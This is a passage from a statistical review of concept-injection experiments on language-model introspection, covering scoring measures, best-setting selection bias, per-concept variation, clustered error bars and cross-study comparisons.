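In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the effect of a single change to the prompt in several ways. They injected a concept into Qwen-32B during the first part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked about it. In one condition, the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The figures are averages over nine concepts. All except d′, a worked calculation, come from the paper:

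| Score | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", injection | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| Probability of "yes", no injection | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| d′ | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Mutual information | 0.61 bits | 1.05 bits |

The same improvement can look very different depending on the measure. The probability of "yes" under injection rose more than a hundredfold, balanced accuracy rose by about 20 points, and mutual information rose by about 70%. The hundredfold increase is the least informative, since it is that large mostly because the starting probability was close to zero.

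Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the probability of "yes" from the model instead of counting its answers. This let them measure a false-alarm rate of 0.2% without running thousands of trials, and d′ needs no correction for zero counts. But the rates are so small that the d′ of 0.1 could be anything from 0 to about 0.3, depending on the exact values that were rounded to 0.2% and 0.3%.

Mutual information answers a different question, namely how much the model's choice reveals about which concept the researchers injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection", shuffled the list between trials, and asked for a number. If P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that they inject concept *i* and the model picks concept *j*, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) are the overall probabilities of each, then

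mutual information = the sum over all *i* and *j* of P(*i*, *j*) × log₂[P(*i*, *j*)/(P(*i*)P(*j*))]

If the choice is independent of the injection, P(*i*, *j*) equals P(*i*)P(*j*), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum total is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

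Mutual information needs no assumption about guessing. A model that always picks "programming" scores zero, however often that is right. But the measure also doesn't require correct answers. With two equally likely concepts, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and so does one that is right 10% of the time, because a reader could reverse its answers. Qwen picked "death" less often on trials with that concept (5.9%) than it did overall (10.7%). This is worse than chance at identifying the concept, but it still adds to the mutual information.

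Mutual information does not measure detection either. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the "no injection" option before calculating it, and they read the choice from layer 62 of 64, not from the model's final output. Without the document, the model's internal state carried 0.61 bits about the concept, while its answers about whether there had been an injection were at chance. Detection was also at chance for the prompt with the highest mutual information of the 24, 1.66 bits. Prompts that improved one measure tended to improve the other in this model (correlation 0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

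In one of those, Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, as false alarms rose to 97%. These figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, compared with 39.9% for Qwen, so Llama with the document is the better detector by the raw rate. But its H − F is −24 points and its d′ is about −1.3. The guessing correction gives about −800%, because it divides by the share of control trials on which the model correctly said "no", which is only 3%.

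## Reporting the best layer, strength or prompt

Lindsey's 20% comes from the combination of layer and strength that worked best for Opus 4.1, and correcting for false alarms doesn't account for choosing the best setting. When a researcher measures many noisy rates and reports the highest, that figure is on average higher than the true rate at that setting.

Each measured rate is the true rate plus some luck, good or bad. The luck averages out over all the settings, but a setting is more likely to come first if its luck was good. The highest measured rate therefore tends to overstate that setting's true rate, and the same setting will usually do worse when someone tests it again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

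### The best of 40 identical settings

In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs 50 injection trials at each of 40 settings, and the model's true success rate is always 15%. Each observed rate typically misses the true rate by about 5 percentage points, so the best of the 40 will average about 27%.

To calculate this, let C(*k*) be the probability that one setting has at most *k* successes. The probability that all 40 have at most *k* is then C(*k*)⁴⁰, and the average of that distribution is 13.3 successes out of 50. A single setting has only a 0.5% chance of reaching 15 successes, or 30%, but there is a 19% chance that at least one of the 40 will. The average best rate rises with the number of settings:

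| Settings tried, all with a true rate of 15% | Average best rate over 50 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 40 | 27% |

More trials shrink the problem. With 500 trials at each setting, the best of 40 would average between 18% and 19%.

The example is extreme because all the settings are equally good, so which one scores highest is pure chance. If instead one setting had a true rate of 20% and the other 39 had a true rate of 2%, the better setting would nearly always score highest, and the reported best rate would average barely more than 20%. Real experiments fall between these two cases.

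Comparing success rates at neighbouring layers can help to distinguish a real effect from luck. Each layer makes a small change to the activations it receives, so a real effect should be nearly as strong one layer earlier or later. If the researcher runs separate trials at each layer, a lucky result at one layer doesn't make high rates at its neighbours more likely. In the example with 40 identical settings, the chance that both neighbours of the winning layer also reach 26% is about one in a thousand. High rates that rise and fall smoothly across several layers are therefore much better evidence of a real effect than a high rate at only one layer.

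### Opus 4.1 at its best setting

If the 20% means ten successes in 50 trials, its 95% interval is about 11% to 33% by Wilson's formula, which gives a slightly narrower range than the exact method. This is a reconstruction, because the paper gives neither the count nor the interval. The interval treats the setting as if Lindsey had fixed it in advance, so it doesn't allow for selection of the best setting.

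Lindsey's four strengths would make 40 settings if each were tested at ten layers. If the true success rate had been 10% at every setting, the best observed rate would have averaged 20%, so even in this extreme case selection would account for about half of the reported figure. The real case was less extreme, because the success rate at strength 2 peaked clearly at one layer. That peak was sharper than in some of the other models, though, so the neighbouring layers provide less support than they would if the peak were broader.

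Other results from Opus 4.1 make it less likely that its best score was luck. Strengths 2 and 4 did about equally well. The same layer was best in a separate experiment, in which the model had to copy out a sentence and, when asked, name a word injected over that sentence. When Lindsey reworded the original question so that the model could talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, the model reported an injection on 18% of 50 trials. That figure is free of selection if the test kept the layer and strength from the original search, but it is another maximum if the test involved a new search.

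Lindsey compared the Claude models, each at its own best layer and strength. Settings have to be chosen separately for each model in some way, because models differ in depth and in the size of their activations. But choosing the best setting inflates some models' scores more than others. A model with a true rate of 20% at one setting and 2% elsewhere would have a best observed rate of about 20%. A model with a true rate of 15% at all 40 settings would have a best observed rate of about 27%, so it would rank higher even though its true best rate is lower.

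Picking the best layer or strength also raises the reported hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate. Control trials have no injection, so they have no layer or strength to vary, and the whole search shares one false-alarm rate. The net score therefore rises by the full amount that luck added to the hit rate at the chosen setting.

The choice of strength also affects controls that include an injection. The 9% rate for random vectors in Opus 4.1 comes from vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Lindsey found no reports with shorter random vectors, so at strength 2, where concept vectors gave about 20%, the matching rate for random vectors would be close to zero, not 9%.

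### A maximum with a cautious baseline

Lindsey also reports a maximum in an experiment on whether models can tell what they meant to say. The researcher writes an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asks whether the model meant to say it. The model usually says it was an accident. If the researcher injects the vector for bread into the text before the reply, the model more often accepts the word as its own.

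For each model, Lindsey reports the largest fall in the rate of these apologies across all layers and strengths. Lindsey measures the fall from the lower of two baseline rates, one from trials with no injection and one from trials with an unrelated concept injected. This is cautious, because a lower baseline makes the fall look smaller.

However, using the lower of the two baselines doesn't fully offset the effect of picking the best setting. Suppose that a model apologises 80% of the time whatever the researcher injects, and that there are 50 trials for each baseline and for each of 40 settings. The lower baseline would average about 77% and the lowest of the 40 injected rates about 67%, so the study would report a fall of about 10 points when there is no effect. A small positive maximum is therefore weak evidence of an effect, which matters because Lindsey reports that many of the other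 models had a fall above zero.

The evidence for Opus 4.1 is better because its apology rate fell across a range of layers slightly past the middle of the network, and didn't fall in the same way when Lindsey injected the vector after the reply. The layer that had worked best in the main experiment had no effect here, so no single layer is best for introspection in general.

### Different scores choose different layers

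The best setting also depends on which score the researcher wants to maximise, so a report of "the best layer" is incomplete without that score. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B detects injections best in the middle layers, while forced naming keeps improving towards the late ones. They used layer 37 of 62 and strength 4 for most of their experiments because that setting had the highest detect-and-name rate. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald found that detection and naming peak 40 layers apart in Qwen, but at the same layer in Llama.

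Random sampling probably had little effect on Macar and colleagues' choice of layer 37. They normally ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, or 50,000 per setting, so the sampling error is a fraction of a percentage point. But they chose the setting and reported most of their results on the same 500 concepts, so layer 37 may suit those concepts better than others.

A bigger issue in their paper is which strength they used to compare two versions of the model. They found that suppressing Gemma's refusals raised detection by 53 points, but they compared the versions at strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. The original model does better at strength 4, where it detects 38.2% of injections. With each version at its better strength, detection rises by about 26 points, and detection minus false alarms rises by about 18. Neither figure is in the paper. Comparing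 the versions at equal strength isolates the effect of the change, while comparing them at their better strengths shows how much the change adds to what the model could already do.

Macar and colleagues repeated this test on five models over a grid of layers and strengths, estimating detection from the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The largest gain in detection minus false alarms was 58.2 points for Gemma and 14.6 points for OLMo-3.1-32B, which reached it at strength 8. Averaged over layers at strength 2, Gemma's gain was 32.9 points and OLMo's was negligible. Reporting only the largest gains would suggest that the method works for both models at any reasonable setting.

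### Selecting strengths and prompts

Lederman and Mahowald selected strengths before averaging over them. They tried nine strengths on Llama, from 3 to 11, and kept 7 to 10. They dropped strengths that produced incoherent answers or had a detection rate below 25% at the best layer. The second rule selects on the outcome they were measuring, so Llama's average detection rates describe only the strengths at which detection works fairly well. The results for strengths 3 to 6 are in an appendix.

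With 821 concepts at each layer and strength, the strengths that passed the 25% rule are unlikely to have passed by luck. Averaging over four strengths also gives lower figures than reporting only the best one. The Qwen experiment used five strengths from an earlier replication by Neev Parikh, so any search for good strengths had mostly happened before it began. The two models' averages therefore come from different selection procedures.

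Prompts offer even more room for choice. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four ways of describing the injection with six choices of background text. The 24 combinations gave Qwen-32B a balanced accuracy of anywhere from 50.1% to 84%, and they highlight the 84% in their list of contributions. They also show all 24 results, which tell a more complicated story:

| How the prompt describes the injection | Balanced accuracy |
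|---|---|
| Accurately, as a change to activations | 70% with the document on introspection, at most 57% without it |
| Wrongly, as a change to the model's weights | 84% with the document on introspection, at most 61% without it |
| Vaguely, as a concept seeming more salient | 68% with no added text, 72% to 84% with any of the five texts |

The model reached 84% when the prompt gave a false account of what the researchers had done, and also when the prompt combined a vague question with meaningless filler text. It never scored above 70% with an accurate account.

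Since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read probabilities directly and averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, random error is a minor concern. The larger concern is that the best prompt for one model may not work well for another. The document that helped Qwen-32B greatly reduced accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B. The best prompt also depends on the score. The best prompt for identifying the injected concept combined a poetic description with a text on the history of introspection in psychology, and it was not one of the prompts that reached 84% for detection.

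Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also selected a prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, but to support a sceptical conclusion. They tried two wordings, and their main figure shows results for the one that reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both wordings reproduced it for the Llama models, but only one did for Qwen-3-32B. Results for the other wording are in appendices.

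This choice suits their question, which is whether models that pass Lindsey's test can also tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. A wording under which a model fails the first test can't answer that. They also chose the layer and strength at which each model detected injections most accurately, which favours the models, so selection is unlikely to explain the models' failure. But selection does affect the detection rates. Singh and colleagues remark that Llama-3.1-70B would seem much better at introspection than Claude by Lindsey's standard, but their comparison uses the best of 50 settings.

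### Is one working setting enough?

One defence of reporting the best setting is that a claim that models can introspect needs only one setting at which they do. Failure at other layers doesn't show that a model can't introspect, just as being unable to hear very quiet sounds doesn't show that a person is deaf. Lindsey calls the result of the copied-sentence experiment an "existence proof", and notes that removing the words "Answer immediately" from its prompt seemed to make the Opus models much worse.

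The defence works only if the best result is too high for chance to explain after counting every setting tried. The main experiment meets this condition even under assumptions that favour chance: that injection has no effect, that the true false-alarm rate is 3.6% (the highest consistent with 100 control trials without a false alarm), and that the model names the right concept every time it says "yes". The chance that at least one of 40 settings would then reach ten successes in 50 trials is about 1 in 2,500. Searching 40 settings in each of the nine production models would raise it to about 1 in 280. Selection therefore doesn't undermine the claim that Opus 4.1 sometimes succeeds.

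The same 20% would be almost no evidence in a smaller study. With ten trials at each of 40 settings and the same assumptions, there is an 86% chance that at least one setting reaches two successes out of ten. The more settings a researcher tries, the more trials an existence claim needs at the setting it rests on.

Ruling out luck isn't enough either. Lederman and Mahowald had plenty of trials to support their claim of direct access, which they later withdrew. But the claim rested on the layers with the largest gap between the two prompts, and prompt length explained part of that gap. Choosing those layers also means choosing the ones where any other cause of such a gap is strongest. A control has to rule out the alternative explanation at the chosen setting, which a clean result averaged over all settings may not do.

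Even a sound existence claim doesn't justify saying that Opus 4.1 notices one injection in five, because that rate depends on which injections are counted. Someone who wanted to use a model's reports to detect tampering would need its average detection rate over the kinds of tampering that might occur, since a tamperer wouldn't have to use the layer where the model is most likely to notice.

### Measuring the chosen setting fairly

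The simplest remedy is to run the chosen setting again and report only the new trials. Singh and colleagues searched with 500 trials per setting, spread over 32 concepts, and then reran the best setting with 250 trials per concept, or 8,000 in all. They left the search trials out of the reported rate. In the example with 40 identical settings, the rerun would give 15% on average instead of 27%.

If the true rate is near 20%, about 700 new trials would narrow the 95% confidence interval to 3 percentage points on either side. That is fewer than the 2,000 trials needed to search 40 settings with 50 trials each.

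New trials with the same concepts can't show whether the setting works especially well for those concepts. A researcher can test this by choosing the setting with one list of concepts and reporting the result with another. Lindsey came close to this by trying the best layer and strength 2 from the main experiment on five lists of 50 words, nearly all of them new. Opus 4.1 had some successes on every list.

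Testing on a separate list of concepts gives an unbiased figure only if that list plays no part in choosing the layer, strength or prompt. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, always added to Gemma, to make the model better at reporting injections. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection on those 100 rose by 74.7 points with no false alarms. But they had tried the vector at many layers and reported the one with the largest gain on the same 100 concepts, which biases the figure upward. The bias is probably small, because their results were good over a broad range of layers. A stricter design would use one list for training, another for choosing the layer and a third for the reported figure.

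Publishing the whole grid of results, with the number of trials in each cell, takes almost no extra work. Readers can then see whether settings near the best one also score well, and can calculate an average or a maximum as they need. A list of the best settings alone is much less useful. Singh and colleagues say they searched strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Gemma-3-27B, but give 2.5 as the best strength in the two-choice test. With the full grid, a reader could tell whether this is a misprint or the result of a further search.

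If new trials are impossible, a permutation test can show whether the best result is higher than luck would produce. If injection had no effect, the answers wouldn't depend on the setting or on whether a trial was a control. The researcher can pool all the answers, randomly reassign them to the settings and the control group, and record the best score in the reshuffled grid. After several thousand repetitions, the share of reshuffled grids whose best score is at least as high as the real one estimates how often luck and selection alone would produce a score that high. Each repetition includes the whole search, so trying more settings makes the test harder to pass.

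The shuffling has to keep related answers together. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the correlation between detecting injections and recovering the concept across their 24 prompts, they shuffled whole descriptions and whole documents, because prompts that share a document tend to give similar results. A researcher with repeated trials for each concept should likewise shuffle each concept's trials as a block. The test gives a probability, not a corrected success rate, so measuring how often the model succeeds still requires new trials.

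## Results concept by concept

Gemma3-27B's detection rate of 38.2% in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is an average over 500 concepts, and 100 trials with each are enough to give every concept a rate of its own. Those rates run from 0% to 100% and pile up towards the two ends. The right-hand column below is a worked comparison with an imaginary model that detects every concept equally often:

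| | Gemma3-27B | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean detection rate | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Median detection rate | 30% | about 38% |
| Concepts detected on at least 90% of trials | 55 | 0 |
| Concepts never detected | 63 | 0 |

With 100 trials per concept, chance would typically move the imaginary model's observed rates by about 5 points, and nearly all would fall between 28% and 48%. Chance therefore can't explain the 63 concepts that were never detected.

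The imaginary model has a general but unreliable ability. Asking again would help, since in five tries it would report a given concept at least once 91% of the time. Gemma detects some concepts reliably and others almost never, and asking again would do little for the 63. It might still detect them under other conditions, because the zeros come from a single layer and strength. Lindsey found that the strength needed varies by concept, but also that Opus 4.1 missed some concepts at strengths high enough for others. He suggests that the model may detect unusual activity only along certain directions, which would produce this unevenness.

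Opus 4.1's 20% success rate could come from ten words that always work or from 50 words that each work a fifth of the time. With 50 trials drawn at random from 50 words, each word came up about once on average, which is too few to tell these patterns apart. If words could repeat, about 18 of them probably never came up.

### What predicts detection

Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 on five extra word lists, which covered famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model did best on abstract nouns, such as justice, betrayal and tradition.

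Gemma's pattern is nearly the reverse. It detected garlic on 100% of trials, chocolate on 99% and trees on 97%, and it also did well with thunderstorms and scorpions. It never detected irony, karma or skepticism. It also never detected pillows, silk or mirrors, so being concrete isn't enough for a concept to be detected. Macar and colleagues describe the concepts that Gemma detects as concrete, sensory and distinctive, and those three objects as generic.

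The contrast between the models is suggestive at best. Opus 4.1 had to name the concept to succeed, while Gemma only had to say that it noticed something. If Lindsey ran 50 trials per list, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two lists' success rates would be about 16 percentage points when both rates are near 20% (my calculation, not the paper's).

To find out how the concepts Gemma detects more often differ from the rest, Macar and colleagues split the 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32% and subtracted the lower group's average vector from the upper group's. A concept's position along the resulting direction in the model's activations accounts for about 31% of the variation in detection rates. The positive end of this direction promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the negative end promotes words such as "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code, science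 and concrete objects fall towards the positive end, and prompts about abstract concepts fall towards the negative end.

Position along the direction has a correlation of 0.61 with detection, and two simpler explanations fit less well. Longer vectors disturb the activations more, but vector length correlates weakly and negatively with detection (−0.15). How strongly a vector promotes the concept's own word has a correlation of 0.37 with detection. So being easy to say is not the main reason Gemma detects a concept.

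Pushing Gemma along the direction during ordinary conversation makes its answers more assertive and less cautious, so garlic may score well because its vector encourages a confident "yes". Macar and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the results. They took pairs of concepts from the upper group, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected both the difference and its exact opposite. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it, yet both did in 23.3% of pairs. A more direct check would be to ask unrelated questions while injecting each concept, and see whether the concepts with the most detections also produce the most false "yes" answers.

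### The word list affects the headline

In one of their experiments, Gemma detected concepts from the upper group 66.1% of the time and concepts from the lower group 8.8% of the time. A list of 50 words with 40 from the upper group would therefore give a detection rate of about 55%, and a list with only ten would give about 20%. The model, layer, strength and prompt would be identical. (Both figures are worked examples.)

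Researchers can unintentionally bias a list like this. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues needed concepts that they could also show as pictures, so all 150 of theirs are concrete nouns. Gemma seems to do better on such words, so its 44.7% detection rate may not carry over to words like "irony". Gemma detected and named 34.7% of the 150 concepts and 41.7% of the 36 that they used with real photographs, but with so few concepts, a gap that size could easily be chance.

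### What 50,000 trials are worth

An error bar should reflect how much the result might have differed with other words. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage assumes that every trial is a separate piece of evidence. For Gemma it gives

√(0.382 × 0.618 / 50,000) = 0.0022, or about 0.2 points.

But the hundredth trial with garlic reveals almost nothing about concepts in general. To learn about those, the relevant sample is the 500 concepts, whose detection rates have a standard deviation of about 33 points. The standard error is then

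33 / √500 = 1.5 points,

about seven times as large. It matches the ±1.5 that Macar and colleagues give for the instruction-tuned Gemma's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which was zero. The 33 points is an estimate, but the averages of 66.1% and 8.8% for the two groups already imply a spread of about 29 points before counting any differences within each group.

Statisticians call this a clustered standard error, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out a statistical approach to language model evaluations that includes it. Let *x* be 1 if the model detects the injection on a trial and 0 if it doesn't, let *x̄* be the overall average, and let *N* be the number of trials. Then

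clustered standard error = (1/*N*) × √[sum over concepts of (sum over that concept's trials of (*x* − *x̄*))²]

The ordinary formula squares each trial's deviation from the average separately, while this one adds up a concept's deviations before squaring. If a concept's trials mostly succeed or mostly fail, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

The loss of information depends on *ρ*, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between concepts. With *m* trials per concept,

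effective number of trials = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

For Gemma, *ρ* is about 0.46, so the 50,000 trials are worth roughly 1,100 trials that each use a new concept. The same estimates show how a researcher could better spend a fixed budget. These are worked values:

| Concepts | Trials per concept | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.6 points |
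| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 1.5 points |

Running 100 trials per concept instead of 10 takes ten times as much compute and barely narrows the error bar on the overall success rate. But it makes the rate for each concept much more precise, and Macar and colleagues needed that precision to study why some concepts work and others don't.

The final test in *Can LLMs Introspect?* had 8,000 trials but only 32 concepts. If those concepts vary as much as Gemma's 500, the standard error is about 6 points, while the ordinary formula gives half a point. Lindsey drew a new random word for each trial in his small experiment, so the ordinary formula is roughly right for it.

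Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran five trials with each of their 150 concepts, and Gemma detected and named the concept on 32.1% of the 750 trials. Their 95% interval is 26.0% to 39.2%, about twice as wide as the interval for 750 independent trials. It should be wider because Gemma's success rate varied by concept. If every concept had a 32.1% chance on each trial, Gemma would have named about 128 of the 150 at least once, but it named only 70. For those 70, it was right on about 69% of trials.

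Another option is a mixed model, which estimates the differences between concepts along with the average. A simple version is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *μ* + *u*

where *p* is the chance of detecting a particular concept, *μ* is the same for all concepts, and *u* differs by concept and follows a normal curve around zero. If the curve is wide, many concepts end up near 0% or 100%, much as they do for Gemma. The researcher can add terms for the prompt, the layer or the category of word, and concepts can have different numbers of trials. One trap is that *μ* describes the concept in the middle of the distribution. For Gemma, that is closer to the median of 30% than to the mean of 38.2%, so a paper has to say which it reports.

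The ±1.5 covers how much the result would vary with another 500 words of the same sort. The words used here were Lindsey's 50 plus 450 that Macar and colleagues chose from 20 categories. The margin doesn't cover a switch to verbs or famous people, because no formula can make a list representative.

### Which concept gets mistaken for which

A confusion matrix shows successes and mistakes for each concept. Each row is an injected concept, each column is a concept the model chose, and the diagonal holds the correct answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues calculated Qwen-32B's mutual information from nine-concept matrices of this kind.

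With the prompt that gave the highest mutual information, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%. It never identified "cats" or "bread". In a separate test, Gemma detected "bread" on 91% of trials, so a concept that is hard for one model and task may be easy for another.

The prompt also affects the results for individual concepts. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described the injection accurately and added their document on introspection, "programming" stayed at 99.7%, but "death" fell from 89% to 5.9%. With this prompt, the average across all nine concepts is 29.7%, well above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Without "programming" and "truth", the other seven average 10.2% (both averages calculated here). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that nine hand-picked concepts are not a systematic sample.

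### A baseline for each concept

A false-alarm rate is harder to define for a single concept than overall, because a control trial has no injected concept. All concepts share the same control trials for detection, but each needs its own baseline for naming, because the concept a model guesses most often will look well identified whenever researchers inject it. Lucky guesses can add very little to the average over a long list of concepts and still account for one concept's entire score.

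The baseline for "apple" is how often the model says "yes" and names apple when the researcher has not injected apple. There are two places to look:

- On control trials, count how often the model names apple and divide by the number of control trials. This works for models with many false alarms, such as the helpful-only version of Opus 4.
- On trials with other concepts, count how often the model names apple and divide by the number of those trials, giving each injected concept equal weight.

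Control trials alone can give a misleading baseline. Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in Qwen3-235B's control trials, so every concept has a baseline of zero. Yet the model wrongly named "apple" on 3,542 of 61,575 injection trials, or 5.8%. If "apple" had been on their list of concepts, and injecting it had not changed how often the model named it, "apple" would have scored about 5.8% even if the model never identified the injected concept. That is higher than the model's average rate of correct naming at some layers.

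Pearson-Vogel and colleagues published enough to calculate baselines for Qwen-32B. They give the share of trials on which the model chose each concept, averaged over all nine injected concepts. That average includes the trials with the concept itself, which have to come out:

baseline = (9 × average share − share when injected) / 8

For "programming", this is (9 × 43.0 − 99.7)/8, or 35.9%. The last two columns below are worked from the published figures for the second prompt:

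| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen when another concept was injected | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 95.6% | 24.1% | +71.5 |
| Programming | 99.7% | 35.9% | +63.8 |
| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% | +38.3 |
| Fear | 10.2% | 0.5% | +9.7 |
| Music | 11.8% | 5.6% | +6.2 |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 0.9% | +3.4 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | +0.2 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| Death | 5.9% | 11.3% | −5.4 |

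"Truth" moves above "programming", and "music" drops below "fear". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead divide a concept's share when it was injected by its average share over all nine concepts' trials. Since that average includes the concept's own trials, the ratio can never exceed nine, and the 8.1 for "love" is close to the maximum. Compared with the baseline in the table, the model chose "love" about 68 times as often when it was injected.

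A concept can have a high baseline because the model confuses it with a related concept, not only because it is a default guess. When "fear" was injected, the model tended to choose "death", which is arguably a near miss. Subtracting the baseline penalises "death" for those trials, and only the full matrix shows that they came from a related concept. Subtraction also limits the score of a favourite guess. "Programming" could not have gained more than 64 points, however well the model identified it.

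### Leaving out the failures

Dropping the concepts that never worked, on the grounds that their vectors must be faulty, raises the average rate. For Gemma, dropping the 63 concepts with no detections would raise it from 38.2% to 43.7%, and keeping only the upper group would raise it to about 66%. The false-alarm rate would stay at zero, so correcting for false alarms would not reveal the change.

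Dropping the concepts that a model never detected inflates the result even when all concepts are equally easy. Suppose a model detects every concept 20% of the time, and the researcher runs five trials with each. About a third of the concepts will have no detections by chance, and the average for the rest will be about 30%.

Some vectors are probably faulty, and researchers can exclude them fairly by using a test that doesn't involve introspection before they ask the model about injected thoughts. Before their main experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked that each vector made the model talk about its concept, such as cats for the "cat" vector. This check would not remove all of Gemma's failures. With "irony" injected, Gemma denied noticing anything but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke, so the vector was clearly having an effect.

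If early results suggest that a model is good with certain kinds of concept, the researcher can test new words of that kind and limit the claim to them. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also held words back, using 50 concepts to choose their layer and strength and keeping 100 others separate. Gemma detected and named 38% of the first 50 and 33% of the other 100, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

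## Comparing figures across studies

In November 2025, a month after Lindsey's paper first appeared, Fonseca Rivera reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had reached 85% accuracy at detecting and naming injected concepts. The paper set this beside a success rate of about 20% for Lindsey's best model. Taken at face value, a small open model was four times as good at introspection as Claude Opus 4.1. But the two tests differed in almost every respect:

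| | Lindsey | Fonseca Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek-7B |
| Training for this task | None | Trained to report injections |
| Where the vector goes | Every token from just before the question to the end of the answer | A single token |
| Strength | 2 or 4 | 40, on a different scale |
| Injection trials | 50, with words drawn at random from 50 | 20 concepts that were not in the training set |
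| False alarms | 0 of 100 | 0 of 60 |

Training is the most important difference between the studies. Lindsey asked whether the ability had emerged without deliberate training, while Fonseca Rivera asked whether a model could learn it. The 7-billion-parameter model before training is therefore the fairer comparison with Opus 4.1, and it showed no sign of detecting anything.

The 85% is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 concepts. With 17 correct, the 95% interval is about 64% to 95% (calculated here). Like Lindsey's figure, the 85% comes from the best setting, and accuracy fell to 55% at a higher strength.

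Fonseca Rivera has since rewritten the paper with a co-author as *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2026). Rivera and Africa no longer compare their result with the 20% and say only that Lindsey found low reliability. They also retested DeepSeek-7B with a new training recipe and 121 new concepts. The model detected 50.0% of injections and named the concept in 38.9%, less than half the earlier figure for the same base model.

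### What training achieves

The best of the seven models that Rivera and Africa trained, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2%. Before training it detected 7.9%. None of the seven gave a false alarm on the plain control trials. The paper lists 125 control trials, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for 125 trials is 2.9% (calculated here).

The headline table doesn't give the injection strength for its figures. They can't be averages over all four strengths in the evaluation, because another of the models, Gemma 2 9B, detected 56% of injections at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Even with perfect scores at strengths 4 and 8, its average would be 87.5%, below its headline figure of 90.8%.

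Other tables in the paper give different rates for what seems to be the same setup. At the same depth, Llama 3 8B has a detection rate of 43.3% in the headline table and 88% in a comparison of layers. At the same layer and token, Gemma has no false alarms in the headline table and a false alarm rate of 5% in a comparison of token positions. The different rates may come from separately trained copies of the models.

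The high rates apply to vectors built the same way as the training vectors. Gemma detected 89% of these, but only 1% to 9% of vectors that Rivera and Africa extracted for the same concepts with three other statistical methods. Those vectors pointed in quite different directions. Training also damaged the models. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics, for example, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

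Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, report even higher figures for Gemma3-27B. After training, it detected every injection of 50 new nouns with no false alarms, and a copy further trained in naming gave the right noun 84.6% of the time. They injected only while the model read the prompt, at strength 1, and asked about detection and naming separately. Some prompts also replaced "yes" and "no" with code words such as "east" and "west", so an injection that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would not have helped on those prompts.

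The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.3% for the naming copy, which is the average of 84.6% on injection trials and 100% on control trials. The same kind of average overstates how well the copy that had learned only to detect could name the injected nouns. It scored 26.6% on the naming task but named just 2.6% of the nouns. Nearly all of its score came from control trials, where it correctly said there was nothing to name 50.6% of the time, even though it had no false alarms on the yes-or-no question.

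Readers can't calculate confidence intervals for these rates because the number of trials behind them is unclear. Thompson and colleagues describe a test with 50 injection and 50 control trials, in which every rate would be a multiple of 2%, but the reported rates of 84.6%, 2.6% and 50.6% are not.

Neither kind of training helped much with related tasks. In one task, the model copied out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a given concept, and Thompson and colleagues measured how much its activations differed between the two conditions. Neither trained copy did significantly better than the original. In a few informal trials, they injected a concept and asked the model to say whether it was a living thing without naming it. When the concept was popes, the copy trained to name concepts answered "Popes". They conclude that the trained skill may have little to do with having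 a model of one's own mind, which is a good reason not to treat a trained model's score of 100% as five times as much introspection as an untrained model's 20%.

In their paper on training, Hahami and colleagues taught the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, to pick out which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and injection strengths, its accuracy rose from 9.6%, about the chance level of 10%, to 60.6%. The trained model reached 100% at its best setting, but so did the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama, which averaged only 14.4%.

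Hahami and colleagues also report that the training carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger, a task the model had not been trained on. Its accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is only 2.2 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance.

### How the 20% travels

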